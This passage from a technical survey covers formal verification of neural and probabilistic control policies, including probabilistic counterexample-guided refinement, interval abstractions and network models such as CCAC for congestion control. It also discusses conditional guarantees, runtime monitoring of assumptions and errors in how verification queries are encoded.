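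The environment now has two kinds of uncertainty. First, an operator can have several outcomes with known probabilities. For example, a block may land on the stack with probability 0.9 and fall on the table with probability 0.1. Second, several operators may belong to the same action, and the probability of each is unknown. To cover the worst case, the verifier allows an adversary, a rule that picks one of these operators in every state.

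Once the policy, the adversary and the start state are fixed, only chance remains. The probability of a path is then the product of the probabilities of its steps. A counterexample is an adversary A and a start state s for which

Pr(σ₁) + Pr(σ₂) + … > p,

where σ₁, σ₂, … are all the paths from s that reach an unsafe state under A. There may be infinitely many of them, since a system can go round a loop any number of times before it fails. But if the whole sum is greater than p, so is the sum of some finite number of its terms, and a verifier can work with those.

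*Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for POMDPs* (Zhang, Wu and Lin, 2017) discusses when a finite set of paths is enough to serve as a counterexample. A finite set may not be enough if the property requires a probability strictly below 1. For example, someone who tosses a fair coin until it lands heads will succeed with probability 1, which violates the bound, but the runs with at most n tosses have a total probability of only 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. A finite set always suffices when the number of steps has a fixed limit. The paper's method is for systems that the controller observes only in part, and it uses such a limit because many questions about these systems are otherwise undecidable.

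### The origins of probabilistic CEGAR

Two papers from 2008 extended refinement to probabilistic systems, though neither dealt with neural policies. In *Probabilistic CEGAR*, Hermanns, Wachter and Zhang group states with predicates and collect abstract unsafe paths in order of decreasing probability until their total probability exceeds p. They then check how much of that probability the real system can produce from one start state.

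They compared their tool with PRISM, a leading model checker for probabilistic systems. On a model of a wireless network, raising the limit of one counter from 5 to 6 increased PRISM's state space from 5.2 million to 12.6 million states and its running time from 93 to 302 seconds. The tool's abstraction stayed at 34,000 states because high counter values did not affect the worst case, and its running time rose from 72 to 88 seconds. On a larger version of the model, the tool took 311 seconds, while PRISM had not finished after two hours. But on a file-transfer protocol in which most details mattered, PRISM took 26 seconds and the tool took 91. The method guarantees only upper bounds, though these matched PRISM's results on every finite model tested.

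For a richer logic, in which one probability bound can appear inside another, Chadha and Viswanathan defined a counterexample as a small model that contains nondeterminism, together with a relation that maps its states to those of the abstraction. They showed that path sets, tree-shaped models and models without nondeterminism cannot serve as counterexamples for some properties. Finding the smallest counterexample is NP-complete, but a polynomial-time algorithm finds a minimal one, from which nothing can be removed without losing the violation. Sets of paths are enough for the simpler property "at most p", and the method for neural policies uses them.

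### Two paths that need different start states

A robot steps through a door. It drifts left with probability 0.3, right with probability 0.3, and otherwise goes straight. There is a hole on one side, and the start condition allows either side. If the robot has drifted towards the hole, it falls in on its next step. The real probability of a fall is 0.3 in both layouts, so the robot satisfies the property with p = 0.5.

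Suppose the abstraction records the robot's position but not the side of the hole. The robot can then fall in the model after a drift to either side, because the hole may be on that side. The worst-case probability of a fall in the model is 0.6, and the counterexample has two paths of probability 0.3 each.

Checking the paths one by one doesn't expose the error, because each matches a real run. "Drift left, fall" happens when the hole is on the left, and "drift right, fall" when it is on the right. The two paths need different start states, and a real run has only one.

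The solver finds this out with a MaxSMT query, which looks for the assignment that satisfies constraints with the highest total weight. Each path contributes a constraint wᵢ, the weakest precondition that a start state must meet for the path to be possible, and its weight is the path's probability. The result is

R = the maximum, over all permitted start states s, of the sum of Pr(σᵢ) for every i such that s satisfies wᵢ.

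Here R = 0.3, which is below 0.5. Refinement separates the two layouts, and each new abstract start state has a worst-case probability of 0.3, so the next round proves the property.

This error would not have occurred if the robot had fallen during its first step. An abstract transition covers all outcomes of an operator, and it exists only if a single concrete state produces all of them. The model loses the link between the outcomes only when the paths continue from different abstract states.

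### Four sources of spuriousness

In March 2026, Vinzent and colleagues published an extension of their predicate abstraction to this kind of property. Holger Hermanns, who worked on the 2008 method, is one of the three researchers. The abstraction itself changes little. Each query still contains one copy of the network, but it now asks for a concrete state whose outcomes fall into a given list of abstract states, not just one. Most of the new difficulty is in analysing counterexamples, which can be spurious for four reasons:

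| | Caused by the environment's transitions | Caused by the policy |
|---|---|---|
| One path | No start state permits the path | Some start state permits it, but the policy picks another action on the way |
| Joint probability | The paths exist, but no single start state permits enough of them | One start state permits enough of them, but the policy follows them only from different start states |

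In the example of the robot at the door, the transitions cause the joint probability, but a small change makes the policy the cause. In this version, there is a hole on each side, and the policy reads a battery level b, which is 0 or 1. After drifting left, the robot walks on only if b = 0, and after drifting right, only if b = 1. Otherwise it stops. The environment now permits both falls from every start state, so the MaxSMT query, which does not include the network, returns 0.6. But the policy allows only one of the falls from each start state, so the real probability is still 0.3.

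The algorithm begins with the unsafe condition as its only predicate and repeats four steps:

1. Find the adversary and abstract start state with the highest probability of reaching an unsafe state. If it is at most p, report "safe".
2. Add unsafe paths to a set, the most probable first. Check each path against the environment without the policy, and refine as soon as one is impossible.
3. When the probabilities in the set add up to more than p, compute R. If R is at most p, either refine or return to step 2 for more paths.
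4. If R is above p, keep only the paths that make up R and check them against the policy, one at a time and then all from a common start state. If they pass, report "unsafe". Otherwise, refine.

The order puts the queries that contain the network last. For step 1, the tool uses a search that explores only part of the abstract graph. The standard method, which repeatedly updates every state's probability, would need the whole graph.

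### The unused probability mass

A low R in step 3 isn't proof that the counterexample is spurious, because the set may hold only some of its paths. Let U be the probability that the set leaves out, which is the counterexample's total minus the sum of the paths in the set. Even if all the missing paths were real and shared the best start state, they could add no more than U. The counterexample is therefore spurious if

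R + U ≤ p.

In the example with the door, the two paths were the only ones, so U was 0. Suppose instead that the abstract probability is 0.9 and that the two paths of 0.3 are the most probable ones. Then U = 0.3 and R + U = 0.6, which is above 0.5, so the algorithm adds the next path. If that path has probability 0.25 and shares a start state with one of the others, R rises to 0.55 and the check moves on to the policy. If it needs a third start state, R stays at 0.3 and U falls to 0.05. The total is then 0.35, which is below 0.5, so the counterexample is spurious.

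Loops could make the algorithm add paths forever. Once the set's total probability exceeds p, the algorithm therefore stops adding paths when the least probable one in the set falls below a threshold (10⁻⁵ in the experiments), and refines instead.

Start witness splitting, the refinement for joint probability, separates start states that permit different paths by their values. If three such states have x = 0, x = 3 and x = 7, it adds the predicates x ≤ 0 and x ≤ 3, and it does the same for every other variable. At least two of the start states must differ, because otherwise one start state would permit all the paths. Every refinement therefore separates two concrete states, so the earlier argument that the loop must end still applies. For single paths, the algorithm reuses the older refinements, including witness splitting for policy-spurious paths.

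The policy check in step 4 can reject a real counterexample because it tests only one set of paths with the highest R, and a different set might also exceed p and agree with the policy. An exact check would have to maximise the probability with the network encoded in the MaxSMT query, which few solvers support. As with single trajectories, a wrong rejection adds runtime but can't make a verdict false, because a "safe" verdict comes only from the abstraction and an "unsafe" verdict only from paths that a real start state follows under the policy.

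A model learned from logs, like that of Wang and colleagues, has another source of error because its probabilities are estimates. Their loop adds the replayed runs to the data, so refinement corrects the estimates as well as the grouping of states.

### Deriving bounds instead of testing one

Developers often don't know in advance which p to ask for. The worst probability in the current abstraction is an upper bound on the real one, and an R confirmed under the policy is a lower bound. The incremental version of the algorithm uses both to narrow an interval that starts as [0, 1]. It lowers p by 0.05 after proving it and raises p by 0.05 after refuting it. It keeps the predicates from round to round and stops when the interval is at most 0.05 wide. If it runs out of time first, the interval is still valid.

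The 32 test cases are probabilistic versions of the block, puzzle and truck tasks from the earlier experiments. Blocks can fall onto the table, tiles can slip into forbidden positions, and a truck that carries more than one package can drop one. The time and memory limits were unchanged. In the table, "filter" means that the policy may choose only applicable actions.

| Policy | Neurons per layer | Filter | Bounds on the probability | Time (seconds) |
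|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks, cost-ignoring | 16 | no | 0.37–0.41 | 18 |
| 4 blocks, cost-ignoring | 64 | no | 0.17–0.19 | 7,553 |
| 6 blocks, cost-ignoring | 32 | no | 0.27–0.30 | 14,227 |
| 4 blocks, cost-aware | 32 | no | 0.27–0.28 | 1,145 |
| 4 blocks, cost-aware | 32 | yes | 0.17–0.44 | unfinished |
| 8 blocks, cost-ignoring | 32 | no | 0.95–1 | 31,376 |
| 8-puzzle, cost-ignoring | 64 | yes | 0.95–1 | 9,630 |
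| Transport | 16 | no | 0.10–1 | unfinished |

The analysis finished in 16 cases. In 10 of them, the upper bound stayed at 1 and the interval closed because the lower bound reached at least 0.95. These results show that a violation is nearly certain from the worst start state, so they are not safety guarantees. The other six have an upper bound below 1, and all are block-stacking policies without the filter.

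Of the 16 unfinished cases, five have an interval narrower than 0.3. For ten others, including every Transport policy, the interval never became tighter than 0.1 to 1.

Analysing counterexamples took more than half the time in six cases. A 2025 workshop version by Vinzent and colleagues gives the exact sizes of the path sets. The largest, for a 6-block policy with 16 neurons per layer, had 420,997 paths, and the tool spent nearly all of its 12 hours on them. The threshold of 10⁻⁵ could not help, because these sets grew while their total probability was still below p. Listing paths one by one is the wrong approach when a violation has very many unlikely variants. Vinzent and colleagues suggest more compact representations of path sets as future work. The filter makes the problem worse, and 9 of the 13 policies that used it didn't finish.

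Searching for the bound often takes little longer than testing one value of p. For the 4-block policy with 64 neurons, searching the whole interval took 7,553 seconds, while testing a single value took between 7,119 and 7,328. A single test saves more time when p is far above the real probability. With p = 0.5, it took 399 seconds for the cost-aware policy with 32 neurons and no filter, while the search took 1,145. With the filter, the search proved the bound of 0.5 after 2,056 seconds, but the single test ran out of time or memory.

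The researchers also gave the problems to five probabilistic model checkers, Storm, ePMC, Modest, PRISM and PET. Only one configuration of Storm solved any of them, a 6-block policy with 16 neurons per layer. It took 180 seconds, compared with less than 80 for the new method. None of the five tools accepts a neural network as input, so the researchers encoded each network as a component of the system, and for three tools they had to round its values. The workshop version called the new approach superior. The final paper concludes more cautiously that such encodings are ineffective. The evidence supports no stronger claim because the comparison included no other tool designed for neural policies.

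### Splitting without a counterexample

*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) deals with a different source of randomness. The environment is deterministic, but the policy chooses its actions at random. For example, it may brake with probability 0.2 in one state and 0.6 in a neighbouring one. States are continuous, and the property covers a fixed number of steps k.

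An abstract state is a region bounded by flat sides, and each action has an interval that contains its probability everywhere in the region. For the two states above, the interval for braking would have to cover at least 0.2 to 0.6. Taking the worst values within the intervals gives an upper bound on the probability of failure. The error from wide intervals compounds over a run. If a failure takes three wrong actions in a row, each with a real probability of 0.2, its probability is 0.008. With intervals that end at 0.5, the bound is 0.125.

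The method splits each region until its widest interval, meaning the largest difference between the upper and lower probability of any action, is narrower than a threshold φ. The region above would be split with φ = 0.33 but might not be with φ = 0.5. Neither the unsafe condition nor the verification result affects which regions are split.

To save time, the method first runs the policy on 1,000 random points in the region. If the probabilities at these points differ too much, it splits the region immediately. Otherwise it computes the probability interval with a mixed-integer program, because a sample could miss the extremes. To choose a split, the method finds, for each permitted direction, the cut that best separates sampled points where an action is likely from those where it is unlikely, then uses the best of these cuts.

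The solver bounds the network's raw scores, and a formula converts them to probabilities. A valid upper bound for one action combines its highest score with the lowest scores of the others. The published formula replaces each of those lowest scores with one minus that score, which is probably a misprint. For two actions with known scores of 0 and −5, it would give the first action an upper bound of 0.002, although its real probability is 0.993.

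Bacci and Parker tested three tasks and mostly chose the longest horizon they could check within three hours. For a car that must not hit the one ahead within seven steps, the results were:

| Shape of regions | φ | Abstract states | Upper bound | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 0.5 | 8,395 | 0.17 | 64 |
| Rectangles | 0.33 | 24,184 | 0.040 | 176 |
| Octagons | 0.5 | 5,895 | 0.12 | 52 |
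| Octagons | 0.33 | 16,899 | 0.031 | 152 |

The lower threshold made the bound about four times tighter but nearly tripled the running time. An optional shortcut treats a region as already explored if it lies inside an earlier one. With rectangles and φ = 0.33, the shortcut cut the time from 176 minutes to 85 but raised the bound from 0.040 to 0.084. On an inverted pendulum over six steps, the bound was 0.057 with and without the shortcut.

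The third task is to keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps. With rectangles and the shortcut, the upper bound on the probability of a violation was 0.63. With octagons, the method proved in about the same time that this probability is 0, so the whole 0.63 came from over-approximation. A user could not have known this from the first result, because the method produces no lower bound and no paths to check. A counterexample-guided loop would have tested whether the violation was real and refined the regions on its paths, but splitting by spread avoids having to list hundreds of thousands of paths.

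## Ruling out counterexamples when the true environment is not known exactly

The methods described so far need something exact to check against, such as equations of motion, a list of operators with known outcomes or an accepted simulator. Nobody has an exact simulator for internet traffic, pedestrians at a crossing or a brake that wears down over the years. An engineer can replay a counterexample in the best simulator available. But if the replay fails, the counterexample may still be possible in the real environment, so calling it spurious is partly a judgement.

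### Proved constraints and assumptions

Suppose the video player that Pensieve controls must never stall, and the verifier returns two runs in which it does. In one run, the buffer drops from 8 seconds to 0 during a download that takes 1 second. An engineer rules out this run by adding the player's rule for updating the buffer to the environment model. In the other, a single chunk takes 60 seconds to download. The engineer finds this far-fetched and rules it out by adding the constraint that no download takes longer than 6 seconds.

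The solver treats both additions the same way, as a few more inequalities, but they have different effects on the verdict. The buffer rule follows from the player's code. Every real run satisfies it, so an UNSAT answer still covers every real run. The limit on download times doesn't follow from anything, and a real run may break it. If H stands for this limit, an UNSAT answer proves only that

every real run that satisfies H at each step is safe.

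The correct verdict is "safe if no download takes longer than 6 seconds". Reporting only "safe" would be the same mistake as discarding start states without proof.

Whether a constraint is proved or assumed depends on the evidence for it, not on its form:

| Constraint | Reason to believe it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Each history shifts by one place per step | The controller's own code does this | Proved |
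| The playback buffer never exceeds its capacity | The player's code enforces the limit | Proved |
| No download takes longer than 6 seconds | Nobody has seen a longer one | Assumed |
| Packets arrive in the order in which they left | This is usually true | Assumed |

Amir and colleagues state that Aurora's sending ratio is never below 1, and the paper on Reinfier by Yang and colleagues calls lower values unrealistic because a receiver can't get more packets than the sender sent. This is true over a whole connection if the network doesn't duplicate packets. Over a short interval, however, the receiver may also get older packets that were waiting in a queue. If 50 packets leave while 80 arrive, the ratio for that interval is 0.625. Whether Aurora could record such a value depends on how its code matches arrivals with departures, so someone has to check the code before treating the limit of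 1 as proved.

### The CCAC model of a network path

*Toward Formally Verifying Congestion Control Behavior* (Arun, Arashloo and colleagues, 2021) presents a network model for cases where the true network's behaviour is not known exactly. Its tool, CCAC, checks hand-written congestion control algorithms rather than neural policies, but verifying either requires deciding what the network may do. The user writes the algorithm and a bad outcome as logical formulas, and the solver Z3 searches for a network behaviour that leads to that outcome.

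CCAC represents the whole path between sender and receiver as one server with a queue, followed by a fixed delay. The server needs one token for each byte it sends, and tokens arrive at the link's rate C. Within these rules it has several freedoms:

- It can hold packets back even when it has enough tokens, as long as no token waits longer than D seconds.
- It can then release the packets it held back in a single burst.
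- It can throw away new tokens, but only while the queue at the slowest link is empty.

If that queue outgrows the buffer, the server drops packets. The user can set the buffer size or let CCAC search for one that produces the bad outcome. With a link of 1 megabyte per second and D = 40 milliseconds, tokens for up to 40,000 bytes can build up, so the server can release 26 packets of 1,500 bytes at once.

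These few rules cover many mechanisms, such as Wi-Fi equipment that sends packets in batches and rate limiters that permit short bursts. The model also composes, meaning a single server, perhaps with a larger D, can do anything two servers in a row can do.

Arun and colleagues leave probabilities out of the model for three reasons. The distribution of delays on the internet is unknown, keeps changing and depends on where one measures it. Many mechanisms inside a network are deterministic. The slowest few connections matter, although they barely affect an average.

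Their first models were "too expressive" and allowed behaviour that no algorithm could handle. A network that may drop every packet, for example, defeats every algorithm, so a counterexample from it is no evidence against any particular one. The final model excludes such behaviour. It also excludes packet reordering, because it describes traffic only by running totals of bytes. Each query keeps the link rate and the fixed delay constant. By the definition above, these are assumptions, since real networks do reorder packets. Such assumptions are common in the field. *Verification and Attack Synthesis for Network Protocols* (2025) lists several formal studies of congestion control that assume the network never reorders or duplicates messages, or never loses acknowledgments.

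Some of CCAC's looseness comes from approximating round-trip times rather than from uncertainty about the internet. *A Performance Verification Methodology for Resource Allocation Heuristics* (2023) explains that an exact round-trip time requires finding the intersection of two lines, a nonlinear calculation that made Z3 time out. CCAC over-approximates the result instead, with looser bounds than necessary. An exact calculation is enough to reject a counterexample that depends on a wrong round-trip time, but no calculation can settle whether a real network would produce an unlucky sequence of delays.

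### Counterexamples that look contrived

Arun and colleagues applied CCAC to three algorithms. The oldest, AIMD, limits the number of bytes in transit to a congestion window, raises the window steadily and halves it after a loss. The bandwidth-delay product, or BDP, is the amount of data that fits on the link itself. In the textbook analysis, a sender loses packets only when its window exceeds the BDP plus the buffer, so with a buffer of 2 BDP, losses should start when the window exceeds 3 BDP.

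CCAC found losses at a window of 1 BDP or less, with a buffer of 2 BDP and delays that vary by up to one round trip. The network loses packets in two groups. The sender halves its window after the first group but not after the second, because both belong to the same window of data. It then has room to send many new packets at once, and this burst causes another loss. The link can end up only half used.

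The network in this trace has to delay and release packets at just the wrong moments, so an engineer might well dismiss it as unrealistic. Arun and colleagues judge the behaviours that CCAC produces to be plausible on real networks, and they defend such traces by pointing to the mechanisms behind them. Wi-Fi links, for example, deliver acknowledgments in bursts, and senders respond with bursts of their own. Arun and colleagues also put an interactive graph online, where readers can change the network's behaviour and see why the model forbids a particular change.

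Arun and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from BBR, an algorithm that probes the network for spare bandwidth. CCAC found a network behaviour that keeps the probe from finding available bandwidth. They worked out a fix by hand, after which CCAC could no longer find a behaviour that forces low utilisation. Facebook had independently adopted the same fix in its own implementation, which suggests that the problem was not an artefact of the model.

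When CCAC returns a counterexample, the user can accept the bad behaviour, improve the algorithm or restrict the network model. A user who restricts the model learns which condition the algorithm depends on. For example, Copa uses at least 50% of the link if only one element on the path adds variable delay, but its worst-case throughput is close to zero if several such elements are in a row. The 50% guarantee therefore depends on an assumption that a sender on the internet usually has no way to check.

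### How much freedom to allow

The main argument for a permissive model is that it covers conditions nobody thought of. AIMD had been studied for decades, but earlier mathematical analyses ignored behavior within a single round trip, where CCAC found the problem. The argument is even stronger for learned policies. Eliyahu and colleagues note that developers train congestion controllers on synthetic networks and expect them to work on real ones. A model that allows only familiar conditions would leave out the cases where training helps least.

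A permissive environment model produces false alarms, which take time and wear down trust. Someone has to read each trace and decide whether it could happen, and an engineer who has dismissed many impossible traces will probably not look closely at the next one. A permissive model also makes proofs harder to obtain and may make a check impossible for any policy to pass.

*CC-Fuzz* (2022) raises different objections to formal tools. These tools analyse a theoretical description of an algorithm, so they can miss bugs in the real implementation, and they become intractable when the network model is more detailed or the run is long. CC-Fuzz instead tests algorithms, using a genetic algorithm to search for network conditions that stress them.

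A reasonable compromise is to start with the permissive model and add assumptions one at a time, only in response to a specific counterexample. The report can then give both the violation found without the assumption and the proof that holds with it, so a reader who doesn't believe the assumption still has the first result.

### How recent work limits the conditions it covers

Restrictions can also enter a query automatically. In *Analyzing Learning-Based Networked Systems with Formal Verification*, Dethise, Canini and Narodytska analyse Pensieve with a mixed-integer solver. They separate properties, which describe how the policy should behave, from domain constraints, which exclude inputs that can't occur. For example, a client can't buffer more video than its buffer holds. This is a proved constraint in the sense used here.

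However, their tool can also infer domain constraints from a training dataset. If an input takes only a few distinct values in the data, the tool permits only those values. Otherwise it uses the lowest and highest values as limits. If the slowest download in the data took 9 seconds, the tool treats a 10-second download as impossible, when all we know is that none occurred in the data. Such a limit is an assumption, and it excludes the unfamiliar conditions that Eliyahu and colleagues worry about. Dethise and colleagues point out that the inference misses relations between several variables. This doesn't harm soundness, because it only makes the model permit more than it should.

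Their most striking result is that one of Pensieve's six bitrates is not the most likely choice for any input. Earlier researchers had only observed that the policy rarely picked it. Because the result concerns single decisions, how widely it applies depends only on the input limits in the query. It holds for every real client if those limits are physical, but only for clients that resemble the data if the limits were inferred from data.

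*C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) describes the congestion controller Canopy under the name C3. The controller builds on Orca, in which a neural network adjusts the congestion window that TCP Cubic, a standard algorithm, suggests. To show why a guarantee is desirable, the paper first reports that random errors of at most 5% in the measured delay made Orca leave much of a link unused.

Each guarantee in C3 has a precondition. For example, if the queueing delay stays above some multiple of the round-trip time, the controller must not increase its window. The verifier covers the whole range of delays in the precondition but uses specific values for inputs that the property doesn't mention, such as throughput and loss. A certificate computed at a loss rate of 1% therefore doesn't automatically apply at 2%. Outside the certified conditions, Orca's design still limits how far the window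 can move from the one TCP Cubic suggests. The network's output a lies between −1 and 1, and the final window is 2²ᵃ times Cubic's, so it is always between a quarter and four times that size. This limit follows from the formula and requires no assumption about the internet.

The 2026 study by Zangooei and colleagues, which drops the transition relation, asks users to write the limits down. They supply a range X of operating conditions and bounds on a perturbation s, and the tool checks that

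f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d for every x in X and every permitted s.

Here f compares the two actions and d is the tolerance. For robustness, every input may change by up to ε in either direction, and f is the size of the change in the action. For monotonicity, only one input may rise, and f measures whether the action moves in the wrong direction. A proof assumes that inputs stay within X and, for robustness, that measurement errors stay within ε.

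Raising one input feature while the others stay fixed can create an impossible input, such as an Aurora history with higher latency but unchanged gradients. A monotonicity violation that depends on such an input could be spurious. The framework lets users change several features together, which helps if they know how the features are related.

### Recording an assumption and watching it at run time

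A conditional guarantee is only useful if the people who run the system know the condition and notice when it fails. A good record would contain:

- the assumption, in the exact form used in the query;
- the counterexample that led someone to add it;
- the evidence that it holds, such as measurements and where they come from;
- the proofs that depend on it.

The solver can help with the last item. If the unsatisfiable core of a proof doesn't contain the assumption, the verdict doesn't depend on it.

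At run time, a monitor compares the assumption with what the system observes. It should raise the alarm early enough for the system to react. Suppose the proof about the video player shows that at least 6 seconds of video are in the buffer whenever a download starts. If the monitor waits until a download has lasted 6 seconds, the buffer may already be empty. It would be better to prove safety for downloads of up to 8 seconds and raise the alarm at 6, which leaves at least 2 seconds to react.

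Some assumptions can't be observed directly. A sender measures the total round-trip time, not how much of it comes from variable delay, so a monitor that uses this measurement can show that an assumption has failed but not that it holds. In CCAC's model, the round-trip time is at most the fixed delay, plus the time needed to empty a full buffer, plus D, the limit on variable delay. If these are 40, 80 and 40 milliseconds, a measured time of 200 milliseconds shows that the network violates the model's assumptions. A measured time of 150 milliseconds is within the 160-millisecond total, but the network could still violate them, because the queue might be empty and the variable delay might be 110 milliseconds.

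After an alarm, a simpler controller can take over. Eliyahu and colleagues mention that some learned systems already have manual rules that override the network, and that whiRL could verify the combined system if someone added these rules to the transition relation. The query would then cover the network while the assumption holds and the rule afterwards, so the verdict would no longer depend on the assumption. This works only if the rule is safe without the assumption, which may be impossible, since no rule can keep a video playing over a dead link, for example.

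### An error in the query itself

Refinement and replay both depend on the query expressing the intended property. One property checked on Aurora is that, under lasting heavy packet loss, the policy eventually lowers its sending rate. whiRL found no violation for k up to 8, and whiRL 2.0 reported a proof for runs of any length. Yang and colleagues later checked the same property with Reinfier and found it false. They attribute the earlier results to an incorrect encoding of the property and report that the whiRL researchers confirmed the mistake.

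If the correction is right, the four-and-a-half-hour proof at k = 5 proves something other than the stated property. Reinfier's results for the other three Aurora properties agree with those of the first whiRL paper, including the finding that the policy does not always eventually raise its rate in excellent conditions. Reinfier's agreement on this point is further evidence against the k = 2 proof as Amir and colleagues described it.

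Yang and colleagues also searched for the level of loss at which the policy behaves as intended. The property covers sending ratios from a minimum up to 100, and it holds only once that minimum reaches about 50, or 98% packet loss. The original minimum was 2, or 50% loss.

The figure of 50 may depend on an arbitrary limit, the maximum sending ratio of 100. Amir and colleagues trained several copies of Aurora and found that some failed to slow down only when the highest recent sending ratio was at least twice the lowest. With a maximum of 100, that can't happen once the minimum is above 50, which is almost exactly Reinfier's threshold. If the tested network is one of these, raising the maximum to 1,000 would move the threshold to about 500. Eliyahu and colleagues describe the constants in their own queries as "fairly ad hoc".

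Refining the environment model can't expose an encoding of the property that misses violations. For example, a run violates "the rate eventually goes down" if every output is zero or more. If the query mistakenly requires every output to be above zero, it misses every run in which the policy holds its rate constant, and it could return UNSAT although violations exist. The refinement loop would then stop with no counterexample to replay, and adding constraints can't make an UNSAT query satisfiable. A query that accepts too much as a violation is easier to catch, because replay tests the property again on the simulated run, provided that test was written separately from the query.

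A simple test for the first mistake is to replace the policy with one known to be bad. A network that always outputs 0 never lowers its rate, so the query for this property must return SAT. If it returns UNSAT, the query is wrong.

Assumptions need a similar test, because assumptions that contradict each other make every property true. One can remove the condition that describes the violation and check that the rest of the query is still satisfiable. One variant of an Aurora property in the Reinfier paper has contradictory assumptions as printed. The latency ratio ranges from a variable minimum up to 1.01, but the reported threshold for that minimum is 98.07. No number is above 98.07 and below 1.01, so the property would hold for any network. This is probably a misprint, since a query with that range would have become trivially true as soon as the minimum passed 1.01.
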